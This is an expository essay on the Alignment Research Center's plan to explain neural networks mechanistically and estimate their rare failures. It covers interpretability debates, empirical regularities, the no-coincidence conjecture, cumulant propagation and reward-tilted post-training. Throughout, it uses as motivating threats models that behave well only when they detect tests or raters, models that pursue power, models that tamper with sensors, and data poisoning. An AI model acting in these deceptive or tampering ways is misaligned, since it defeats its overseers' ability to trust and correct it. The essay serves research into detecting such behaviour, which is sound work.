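Different substitutes can still suggest different mechanisms for the same prediction. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which country is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. When they used the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replaced this chain. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it could omit steps that the model takes. If post-training changed one of those steps, an explanation based on the shorter graph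 might not predict the effect.

### Complete or partial understanding?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued over whether interpretability should aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. Researchers with more pragmatic aims prefer to start from a particular task and understand only as much of the network as the task requires. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the more ambitious aim in their 2025 commentary "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability", which *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites.

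OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) argues for complete reverse-engineering because an explanation at the most detailed level needs fewer assumptions, so it could give us more confidence in what a model will do. The article also discusses an alternative, reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This is already useful for noticing signs of deception, but the article warns that it may stop working as models change.

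According to the same article, mechanistic interpretability has been less immediately useful so far, and large parts of even the sparse models remain uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues worry, more fundamentally, that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would produce larger explanations without making the models much easier to understand. ARC does not need people to understand its explanations, but an algorithm would still have to find them.

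Another argument for partial understanding is that it takes less computation. Gao and colleagues consider the computation needed to understand a leading model on all its training text prohibitive. They propose training a sparse network, connected to the model by bridges, on a narrow set of important cases such as deception or refusal. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest that decomposing a model using only part of its data might take much less computation. Both groups ultimately want complete explanations, so the two sides of the dispute have more in common than their stated aims suggest.

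The Alignment Research Center criticises the field from the ambitious side, arguing that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. The largest network in its collection that it believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. In the 432-weight network, its researchers worked out what five of the 16 internal units approximately compute, but most of the others were too densely connected to analyse in the same way. The researchers used the idea they found in those five units to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the 432-weight network's accuracy.

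This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes to explain a language model by naming its features, because the features were clear and the explanation was still incomplete. It is a weaker argument against partial understanding, since Gao and colleagues predicted their network's mistake on long lists even though they couldn't estimate its overall loss.

In a task-driven study of the refusal, researchers can collect many versions of the request and look for the mechanism directly, without having to explain the rest of the loss. But they would have to repeat much of this work for each new behaviour, and they could easily miss a dangerous one that nobody had thought to study.

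## Which facts should an explanation take as given?

A language model usually predicts "Obama" after "Barack". We could analyse the network to find out how its weights store this association, but not why the two words occur together in text. The words occur together because a man of that name became president of the United States, for political and historical reasons outside the network. Matolcsi uses this example to introduce what ARC calls an empirical regularity, a fact about the data that an explanation takes as given instead of deriving.

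Any explanation of a language model's loss needs some facts like this, but it is hard to decide which ones to allow. Suppose a model has behaved well in every test where the prompt asked it to. It would be no help to call this an empirical regularity that comes from the training data and needs no further explanation, because we could say the same of a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. But if we allowed no empirical regularities, an explanation of why a model predicts "Obama" would have to include the history of the world.

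### Apples, the Moon and a limited budget

According to Matolcsi, ARC planned in 2025 to rely on its proposed scoring rule, which rewarded explanations only where they mattered, rather than draw a clear line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't. An automated search would then improve the explanation piece by piece until it had used a set amount of compute, equal to a small percentage of the compute used for training.

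The scoring rule would have to treat simple regularities rather like axioms, so that the search gained nothing by finding deeper reasons for them. It would have to treat good behaviour in tests differently. If a model behaves well because it seeks power and has inferred that good behaviour will help it get power, the search should score better by finding both the goal and the inference.

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can write such a rule. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but knows no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that listed them. But a search rewarded for such derivations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more compute than training the model did, and the search might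 never reach the mechanisms that matter for deception. ARC calls the problem of directing the search's limited effort "capacity allocation".

We might avoid the problem by explaining only the model's reasoning, not its knowledge of the world. Matolcsi objects that the two are probably hard to separate. Some of the knowledge also matters for safety. For example, to estimate how likely a model is to encounter a signal to start a coup, we may need to explain its predictions about the inputs it will receive in use. The reasoning, like human psychology, may also be full of quirks that the model itself could not explain, and the search could waste its budget on those instead.

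ARC also considered starting from the catastrophes it wants to prevent. A weaker but trusted model, given much more time, might be able to judge whether a stronger model's action is catastrophic. Researchers could treat the two models as one computation and try to explain why the judge so rarely classifies an action as catastrophic. They could then work backwards from the judge's answer to the parts of the stronger model that affect it. Matolcsi reports that ARC had no method for working backwards, and he did not think that adding a judge brought ARC much closer to solving the allocation problem.

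One reply to Matolcsi was that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A network learns to memorise "Obama" but to treat falling apples and falling pears as cases of one rule, without being told to do so. It learns this because doing so reduces the loss, so a search for explanations might be able to take as given only what the network learned to take as given. This does not answer Matolcsi's earlier objection that such a search might still miss scheming.

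### Explanations that only cite a goal

We often explain events by saying that somebody wanted them to happen. Matolcsi doesn't know where a shop buys its food, but he expects to find food there because the staff are fairly competent and their job is to fill the shelves. He calls this a teleological explanation, and he expects explanations of what AI systems do in the world to need some steps like this.

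The danger is that such an explanation can be true of both a safe system and a dangerous one. If the system in charge of ARC's diamond is competent and aims to make the cameras show the diamond, they will show it whether the system guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Similarly, "the chat model refuses because it is good at getting high scores from raters" could describe a model that avoids helping with break-ins or one that refuses only when a rater might see the reply.

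In its 2022 essay on anomaly detection, ARC set aside a related explanation, that a model's predictions match reality because developers trained it to match reality. Once training is over, the weights determine what the model does with each input, so its behaviour should be explainable from the weights and the properties of the inputs. Such an explanation doesn't cover the people and other systems the model relies on, because their workings are not in its weights.

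Matolcsi is particularly worried about an AI system that hires people or builds another AI system to do its work. Christiano agrees that this is a problem and does not claim to solve it. He says that the first system would also be uncertain whether its successor was aligned, and that ARC would try to give that system the same techniques it hopes to give human researchers.

### Explain the computation, learn the data

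ARC was previously willing to treat some facts about computations as empirical regularities, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In his 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano says he now considers this a mistake. If the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to say why "the model tells the truth" needs one.

The new plan has four parts:

1. Explain everything that is purely computational. For example, given a chess program and a particular opponent, ARC should be able to deduce how much the loss of a queen reduces the program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing a set of games.
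2. Allow empirical regularities only where the inputs come from an unknown source, such as human writing.
3. Learn these regularities from data, preferring simple ones.
4. Taking them as given, deduce the network's behaviour from its weights.

This largely removes the allocation problem for computation. Since the advice is meant to cover all the structure that training put into the network, nobody has to decide in advance which behaviours to explain. Christiano acknowledges that researchers would still have to choose which facts about the data to learn, and he proposes learning roughly the same facts as the model does. An explanation could then take the falling apple and the orbiting Moon as two separate facts if the model had not learned the connection between them.

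The plan treats outside tools the same way. Matolcsi asked what ARC would be explaining if an explanation could include only what the model knows about the web or a Python interpreter. Such an explanation might show only why the model expects to succeed, not why it does. Christiano says the aim is to explain the actual success, using learned facts about the environment, such as that a calculator gives correct answers. He thinks an explanation with enough facts about the environment to predict the loss will include at least everything the model could have learned about it.

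This matters because a model may learn facts that people don't know. Mike Winer of ARC gives the example of chemicals that make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the model learned this during training, the advice would come to include it too, so the estimator could use it to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

### Why "the model behaves well" is not a simple fact

Christiano's preference for simple facts is meant to solve the original dilemma without a fixed line between facts an explanation may take as given and facts it may not. We can compare how simple two facts are by counting bits. If each word is one token from a list of 100,278, recording that "Obama" often follows "Barack" takes about 33 bits to name the two tokens and a few more to give a rough probability. "Model $M$ always behaves well when we ask it to", by contrast, is about as complicated as $M$ itself,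 according to Christiano. For a model the size of Olmo 3, that could mean up to 512 billion bits.

He grants that such a fact could be true of the data, since somebody could draw texts at random and throw away any on which $M$ behaves badly. But this hypothesis about where the texts came from is too complicated for any reasonable learning method to adopt. A method that prefers simple facts would instead look for many small regularities in the data and derive the model's good behaviour from them and the weights.

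Sometimes there are no simpler facts to find. If the data are input-output pairs from a random function, the shortest explanation is a list of the pairs. Christiano expects models capable of scheming to be different, because they contain machinery for planning, memory and inference, and their behaviour follows from how this machinery works.

The argument depends on describing the data without referring to $M$. The estimator already has the weights of $M$, so if a description of the data could refer to them, "these are texts on which $M$ behaves well" would take very few bits. Forbidding such references is natural for text that people wrote before the model existed. Post-training is harder, because the model writes its own responses in reinforcement learning, and a developer might keep only the ones that pass a check. An explanation would then need to treat the model's writing and the developer's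 check as computations, rather than take the surviving responses as facts about the world.

### Learning about data from samples

This plan seems to contradict itself, because a mechanistic estimator may not assume that unseen behaviour resembles sampled behaviour, yet the plan learns facts about data from samples. Winer accepts that sampling is the only way to find out how often people ask for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice. He justifies the exception by pointing out that, although training may have optimised the weights to fool us, nothing has optimised the parameters of nature to do so.

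He illustrates the method with a simple case. We have $T$ samples of a number $x$, which follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and an unknown mean $\mu$. We want the average of some function $f(x)$. A sampler would calculate $f$ for each sample and average the results. Winer's alternative is to use the samples only to infer the mean, and then to calculate the average of $f$ over the inferred distribution. If $g(\mu)$ is the average of $f$ when the mean is $\mu$, the expected squared errors for large $T$ are about

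$$\text{sampling: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]}{T}, \qquad \text{inferring the mean: } \frac{\sigma^2\, g'(\mu)^2}{T}.$$

Both errors shrink as $1/T$, but the second is never larger than the first and can be much smaller. Suppose $x$ measures how unusual a request is and has a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a model fails whenever $x$ is above 3, it fails on 0.135% of requests.

- With 1,000 samples, a sampler expects to see 1.35 failures, and about a quarter of the time it will see none. Its typical error is 0.116 percentage points, almost as large as the failure rate itself.
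- The inferred mean is typically wrong by about 0.032, which changes the estimated failure rate by only about 0.014 percentage points. A sampler would need nearly 70 times as many samples to be this accurate.

This improvement depends on assuming that the distribution is Gaussian. Suppose that 1% of requests came from a distribution with the same mean but three times the standard deviation. The true failure rate would be 0.29%, but an estimator that still assumed a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 would put it at about 0.135%, less than half the true rate. Winer says the method probably needs at least some prior assumptions about the distribution. Such assumptions are much harder to justify for human language than for a single number.

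The second step is also easy here because $f$ only checks whether $x$ is above 3. If $f$ were a language model, calculating its average over a known distribution would be the unsolved problem that the matching sampling principle describes.

Winer's one exception to his claim that nature is not trying to fool us is data poisoning, where somebody plants misleading examples in the training data. Users can cause a similar problem after training. Someone trying to get into a neighbour's email account may keep rewording the request until the chat model helps, so the requests developers have already collected may be a poor guide to the ones that will make the model fail.

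### How much of this has ARC tested?

ARC has done little concrete work on real data. Winer says it has spent "very little time" on these problems, although he now sees them as a series of bounded technical questions rather than a problem nobody knows how to approach. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists separating facts about the environment from computation as one of ARC's most ambitious goals. In the discussion below the essay, he says the project would work on purely computational phenomena first and observable phenomena in a second phase.

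Christiano defends this order by arguing that computation is the hard part. He thinks that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter, where unexplained facts about the world could not be the cause. This makes the plan easier to test. But success in those settings would not show that researchers can find the right facts about human writing. In 2025 an ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that any realistic use of the method for alignment will face this problem.

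In the same discussion, ARC researchers and others considered replacing real inputs with a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. A second network would classify the model's response as catastrophic or not. The rate of catastrophes would then be a precisely defined mathematical quantity that didn't depend on unknown data. But developers would have to train the generator on real data, so an explanation of why it produces "Obama" after "Barack" would still depend on the same fact about the world.

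Under the 2026 plan, researchers could perhaps use a learned generator as their description of the data. They would then have to trust that it resembles what real users write, including in the rare cases that matter most. Christiano accepts in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that any description of the real world will have to be learned, and that how well it generalises matters. A generator is itself a trained network, so Winer's argument that nothing has optimised nature to fool us does not automatically apply to it.

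### Is people's conduct a simple fact about text?

Many regularities that help predict text are about how people behave. Professionals usually decline improper requests, and people sometimes cheat when they think nobody is watching. These facts take few words to state in English, but using them to predict tokens is much harder than using the fact about "Barack". An explanation would need a way to recognise a professional and an improper request in almost any wording, which might require a large learned network.

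Christiano's plan allows for this, since he expects to represent facts about the environment with the same flexible methods that machine learning uses. He compares the full collection of facts, very roughly, to a subset of the model's own parameters. But as the facts become more complicated, they may start to include machinery the explanation was supposed to analyse.

Suppose that writers refuse 95% of requests for help breaking into a computer. An explanation of the base model's loss can take this fact about writers as given. But the fact would hold whether the network predicts these refusals by inferring harm or by detecting the word "hack", so we have to examine the weights to find out which mechanism it uses.

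Explaining the chat model's refusals takes fewer facts about how people behave than explaining the base model's loss. The loss depends on what people wrote after each request, so we need to know how often they refused. How often the chat model refuses depends only on its weights and the requests it receives. The way professionals respond has already influenced the weights during training, so we don't need it as a separate fact. But if the model works as an agent, people's reactions become part of its input, and we need facts about their behaviour again.

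The behaviour described in training text can also affect what machinery a network develops. Christiano notes in *Returning to ARC* that the training data contain many examples of agents pursuing ambitious long-term goals, which make it easier for training to find reasoning that serves such goals. How often these agents appear is a fact about the text, but any planning the network learned in order to predict them is machinery, and post-training might make the assistant use it. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues more generally that aligning models by choosing their data requires understanding how data shapes a network's structure and how that structure determines generalisation. So even if we had a complete list of facts about the text, we would still need to know what structure this particular network had learned from it.

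## Can a full explanation be found at a cost comparable to training?

An explanation of what a network has learned could exist but take far too long to find. Similarly, a lock's combination can fit on a slip of paper, but a thief may have to try every possibility to find it. ARC's plan relies on the claim that every surprising fact about a trained network has an explanation, and on the separate claim that an algorithm can find it with about as much computation as training took.

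### Does an explanation always exist?

The belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the no-coincidence principle, which holds that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good informal account of why, but they can prove the pattern only by assuming strong versions of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem.

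The principle is too informal to prove or refute, so ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) proposes a precise version about circuits. Each circuit takes $3n$ bits, returns $3n$ bits, and is reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence, called $P$, is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

To see why $P$ would be surprising, suppose the circuit scrambles its inputs at random. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is

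$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

If $n$ is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect 1,024 of them to give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The probability of finding none is about $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have property $P$ for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

ARC conjectures that every circuit with property $P$ has a reason of some kind, and that a fast checking algorithm $V$ can recognise it. $V$ receives the circuit and some advice, and it meets two conditions:

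- For every circuit with property $P$, some advice makes $V$ accept, and the length of this advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

The 99% matters because with 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC's researchers, like most experts, believe this is false. With 99%, $V$ only has to detect structure that could produce $P$. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest. Its chance of having property $P$ is then about 37%, so $V$ has to accept such circuits even though most of them lack the property, and the advice gives a reason to take $P$ seriously without proving it.

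Nobody has proved the conjecture. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher says many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. ARC proved a similar statement about counting triangles in random graphs, but decided the setting was too simple to be informative. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

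Even if the conjecture is true, the advice for a large network could still be far too long to use, because a length that is polynomial in the circuit's size can be enormous. For a circuit with a trillion parts, the square of its size is $10^{24}$. ARC thinks advice of nearly the same length as the circuit would be enough, but this is a further guess.

Matolcsi, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, doubts the no-coincidence principle but accepts that it may be true. The case that worries him most is the conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of four. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it.

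The obvious heuristic argument gives the wrong answer. There are $2^{400}$ ways to fill a 20 × 20 grid. Two random rows agree in exactly half their positions with probability 0.176, and the grid has 190 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices of this size is

$$2^{400} \times 0.176^{190} \approx 10^{-23}.$$

Yet mathematicians know algebraic constructions that explain why Hadamard matrices exist for many sizes. These constructions don't cover every multiple of four, though the Hadamard conjecture says a matrix exists for each. According to Matolcsi, ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false, or true for a simple reason that nobody has found.

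One long-unproved conjecture is weak evidence against the principle, since someone may still find the reason for the pattern. It is stronger evidence against the claim that explanations take little work to find, because mathematicians noticed the pattern by constructing examples and still have not explained it after decades of further work.

### Searching for the model and its explanation together

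ARC's 2022 argument that explanations can be found with compute comparable to training depends on how large the explanations are. Suppose a network takes $k$ bits to write down and developers find it by trying all $2^k$ possibilities. If its explanation also takes at most $k$ bits, and a program can score any proposed explanation, trying every explanation takes no more attempts than trying every network.

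Developers train a network in small steps, so the argument has to work at each step. Suppose they try random changes to the weights and keep one that helps. If a helpful change takes 20 bits to specify, they will need about $2^{20}$ attempts, or roughly a million. If the matching change to the explanation also takes 20 bits, finding it takes about a million more, which doubles the total. If it took 30 bits, finding it would take about a billion attempts, a thousand times as many as the training step.

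This works only if the explanation is up to date before each step. Researchers who missed ten steps might have to find 200 bits at once, and nobody could try $2^{200}$ combinations. They might recover the missing pieces one at a time, but only if each piece improved the explanation on its own.

Christiano's own counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to fixed rules. Some patterns of five live cells, called gliders, move one cell diagonally every four steps. By travelling across the grid, a glider can create a correlation between distant parts of it. An explanation of that correlation has to describe gliders, which are not part of the rules. A search that adds no more to the explanation than training adds to the model might never find such a pattern.

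His solution is to run the game and look for such patterns. A glider fits in a 3 × 3 box, so if every cell is equally likely to be on or off, a glider in a given orientation occupies a given box with probability $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512. A grid of a million cells would start with about 2,000 of them, although neighbouring cells would soon destroy many. A search that examined as many random cells as the model simulates should therefore find gliders about as quickly as they form in the model.

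The repair is convincing for patterns that form by chance, but language models also receive text that people choose deliberately. A user trying to break into a neighbour's email account might write a very unusual prompt, and a search through ordinary text would probably never find the mechanism it triggers. Christiano called the overall conclusion plausible and said he had left out many complexities.

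He also argued that if explanations are too hard to find, alignment has a deeper problem. Suppose a model can predict the results of many actions. Some of these actions keep people safe, while others only tamper with the sensors so that people appear safe. ARC's related conjecture is that we can efficiently find a program that tells these actions apart. If we can't, we could not train a system to warn us about tampering, even with perfectly labelled examples.

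Prime numbers offer a simpler test case for this idea. A quick test based on a theorem of Fermat accepts every prime, but also usually accepts a few other numbers, such as 561, for a different reason. Mathematicians have found better tests that separate the two groups. ARC wanted to know whether an algorithm could make this improvement mechanically. In 2022 Christiano had no strong argument that either kind of search is always tractable, and no convincing counterexample. The link between the two conjectures makes the question more important without making a favourable answer more likely.

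### Building the explanation during training

In 2025 ARC turned the idea of a joint search into a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that mechanistic estimates can be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Let $T$ be a training algorithm and $s$ the random choices it uses, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Training produces the weights $\theta = T(s)$. The conjecture is that every $T$ has an explaining algorithm $E$ that uses the same choices to produce the advice $\pi = E(s)$, in a time of

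$$\mathrm{Time}(E) \le O(\mathrm{Time}(T)).$$

For a question $c$ about the network from one training run, let $\hat a$ be the estimate, $a$ the true average output and $v$ the variance of the output. On average over both the questions and the training runs, the estimates must be as accurate as those of a sampler that runs the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[(\hat a-a)^2\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}[v].$$

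The estimator still has to be mechanistic and run as quickly as sampling. Removing the time limits on $T$ and $E$ would return us to the earlier version, in which good advice exists but perhaps nobody can find it.

If $E$ takes exactly as long as $T$, training and explaining the model takes twice as long as training it alone. But the $O$ in the time limit allows any constant factor, so the conjecture would still hold if explaining always took a thousand times as long as training. The conjecture is also only that a suitable $E$ exists for each training algorithm, so somebody would still have to invent one for the algorithm that developers use.

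$E$ has access to the whole training run because programs can be obfuscated, or scrambled, which is the reason Mike Winer of ARC gives for watching training. Suppose a program adds two numbers, subtracts the second, and returns 1 if the result equals the first. It always returns 1, and the reason is obvious. A programmer then scrambles the code.

The scrambled program still has a short explanation, which consists of the original program and the random choices the scrambler made. Anyone who has both can repeat the scrambling and check that it gives the same code. But no efficient method could recover them from the scrambled code alone. The programmer already had both and could have saved them with almost no effort.

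ARC has suggested one way to build the estimator. If a network has structure that would make a simple estimator inaccurate, understanding that structure should also let us describe the network more briefly. Researchers could therefore look for an estimator that needs no advice for networks that can't be compressed, and give it a compressed version of any other network as advice. ARC says it is unclear whether an algorithm could learn the compressed version during training. But the idea is a reason to start with random weights, which can hardly be compressed.

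### Cumulant propagation in random networks

The strongest result so far is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the layer below and applies a fixed function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Wu and colleagues gave these networks random weights and tried to estimate each network's average output over random Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it.

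Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the values in each layer with statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how the values depart from a Gaussian distribution. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and every other cumulant is zero.
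2. Use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums in the next layer. This step introduces no new error.
3. Approximate the fixed function by a polynomial that fits it well over the likely range of values, and use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the layer's outputs. Ignore cumulants above a chosen order.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each layer, and report the average at the end.

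A small example shows where the errors come from. Suppose two units each receive an independent standard Gaussian input and replace negative values with zero. Their outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The next unit computes $0.6h_1 - 0.8h_2$, which has an average of −0.080 and a variance of 0.341, and again replaces negative values with zero. If we treat the weighted sum as Gaussian, we estimate an average output of 0.195, which is 22% higher than the true average of 0.160.

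The error occurs because a sum of only two such terms is far from Gaussian. In a wide random network, each unit adds up hundreds of terms, so the approximation is much better, and higher-order cumulants can correct much of the remaining error. But a layer of 256 units has 256 averages, about 65,000 second-order cumulants (counting each pair in both orders) and nearly 17 million third-order ones. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the highest-order cumulants, which reduces the running time by a factor of about the width of the network.

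They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that the fixed function is a polynomial. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, where the fixed function replaced negative values with zero, the method beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which matters for estimating how often a model fails.

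Depth is a serious limitation. For a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, Wu and colleagues conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error, relative to the output's variance, of at most about $(L/n)^K$, up to a constant factor. With $K=3$, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would make this bound 512 times as large.

In 2026 ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge because its methods break down as networks get deeper and it was confident that others could improve them. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units. According to jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running*, the next round used 32 layers and offered $50,000 in prizes.

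Entrants have made some progress at this depth. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) reports an adjusted score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling baseline on 50 public test networks, with a raw squared error about 2.7 times lower. These are one entrant's figures, not final results. The method passes ARC's rough test of avoiding random sampling because it averages over a fixed set of carefully spaced inputs. But it still relies on running inputs through the network, so it does little to explain the network.

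Random networks also leave the hardest part of ARC's plan untested, because they have learned nothing. They have no structure to explain, so the advice is empty. Wu and colleagues showed that deduction can beat sampling, but not that an algorithm can find advice with as little compute as training takes to find weights.

### Networks that have learned something

The most direct attempt to build an explanation during training uses an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and training changes only the weights out of it. Cumulant propagation is unreliable here because it ignores high-order cumulants, which training can make large. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and uses its coefficients as the advice. ARC's researchers believe an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside the weights.

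However, an estimator still has to turn the coefficients into an average output, which requires an infinite sum. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input. It was still looking for a more efficient method for other cases. Even with such a method, the result would be limited, because language models have many layers and training changes all of them.

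The evidence is weaker for networks that predict text. In Wu and Hilton's experiments on the rare outputs of small transformers, methods based on the network's activations performed worse than importance sampling. One likely reason is that a trained network's activations differ from a simple Gaussian model in ways that affect rare outputs.

The Alignment Research Center has studied trained networks more closely in its AlgZoo collection. It fully explained a network with ten weights. The next network has 32 weights and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers used approximate symmetries in its weights to deal with several regions of possible inputs together, instead of checking every region separately.

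Their estimates of its accuracy were about as good as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, they added random noise to the weights many times and averaged the error over the altered networks. They think they more or less understand this network, but are less sure than they were about the smaller one.

They have not managed this for the network with 432 weights, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The main idea they found in it is to leave out one number and calculate the largest of the rest. For the numbers 3, 9 and 7, leaving out 3 or 7 gives 9, but leaving out 9 gives 7. The result changes only when we leave out the largest number, and it then equals the second-largest.

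ARC's hand-built network calculates all ten of these quantities with 22 internal units, six more than the trained network has. ARC's descriptions of the trained units it worked out are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated units. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically as well as sampling does.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have done this with a tool called ATLAS. According to a summary written by a language model, the tool calculated an accuracy of 0.953019 from the weights, exactly the figure that sampling gave. The code is private, so outsiders can't check it, and the exact match is a reason for doubt. An estimate from a million random inputs would typically be off by about 0.0002, and sampling would need something like 180 billion inputs to reliably match an independent calculation to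 six decimal places. The figures could also match because both came from the same inputs. In that case, ATLAS would have explained which of those inputs the network got wrong, but not deduced how often it goes wrong in general.

Christiano had written earlier in the same discussion that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", a more pessimistic assessment than the one in AlgZoo. This may be because ARC wants an algorithm that finds explanations by itself. People worked out the explanations of the networks with 10 and 32 weights, which is some evidence that explanations exist but almost none about how much compute it would take to find them automatically. Olmo 3 has a billion times as many weights as the larger of these networks.

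### How likely do researchers think success is?

Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second claim, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He gives ARC's most ambitious goals a lower chance, about 10%, because they also include dealing with real-world data and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He says that ARC will give up on any method that scales worse than training. If the whole approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

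Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance, but he puts it at about zero. He admits this may sound overconfident, and says that, given the stakes, any higher figure would have obliged him to keep working there. His estimate is therefore partly a decision about his career. Christiano runs ARC and is trying to recruit people to it, so neither man is a neutral judge. Their figures are best read as summaries of the arguments above, because nobody has a record of similar projects to calculate the odds from.

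They broadly agree on what would count as progress. Matolcsi would be impressed if ARC explained several networks trained for the same task, but would want to look closely at the method before changing his mind much. If a single method explained networks trained for different tasks, he would be "extremely impressed and surprised", and would begin to hope it could work on realistic models.

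## How does post-training change what the base model predicts?

Post-training changes how likely a model is to give each possible response, and we can describe this change without looking inside the network. A base model gives at least a little probability to every response, including a refusal to help someone break into an email account. If post-training changed these probabilities according to a simple rule, researchers could combine that rule with an explanation of the base model to predict what the assistant does.

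### Tilting the base model towards reward

Such a rule exists for an idealised version of reinforcement learning. Let $p_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for that response. The developer looks for a new model $q$ that earns a high average reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

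The second average is the divergence of the new model from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. To find the best $q$, define

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p^*(y\mid x)}\right].$$

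The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The average in the second term is also a divergence, so it is smallest when $q = p^*$. The best possible model is therefore $p^*$, the base model tilted towards high rewards.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the base model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

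Suppose the base model gives a certain response with probability 0.01, that response earns a reward of 1, every other response earns 0, and $\beta = 0.2$. The formula multiplies the probability of the rewarded response by $e^5 \approx 148$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 148.4}{0.01\times 148.4 + 0.99} \approx 0.60.$$

Similarly, if the base model refuses 5% of requests to break into an email account, and only refusals earn the reward, the tilted model refuses 89% of them.

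This is close to what it means to specialise an explanation. For any behaviour $B$, the tilted model's rate is a ratio of two averages over the base model's own responses:

$$\Pr{}^*(B) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[\mathbf{1}_B(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B(y)$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The additional advice would only have to describe the reward and $\beta$. If the reward comes from a reward model, however, that network needs an explanation of its own.

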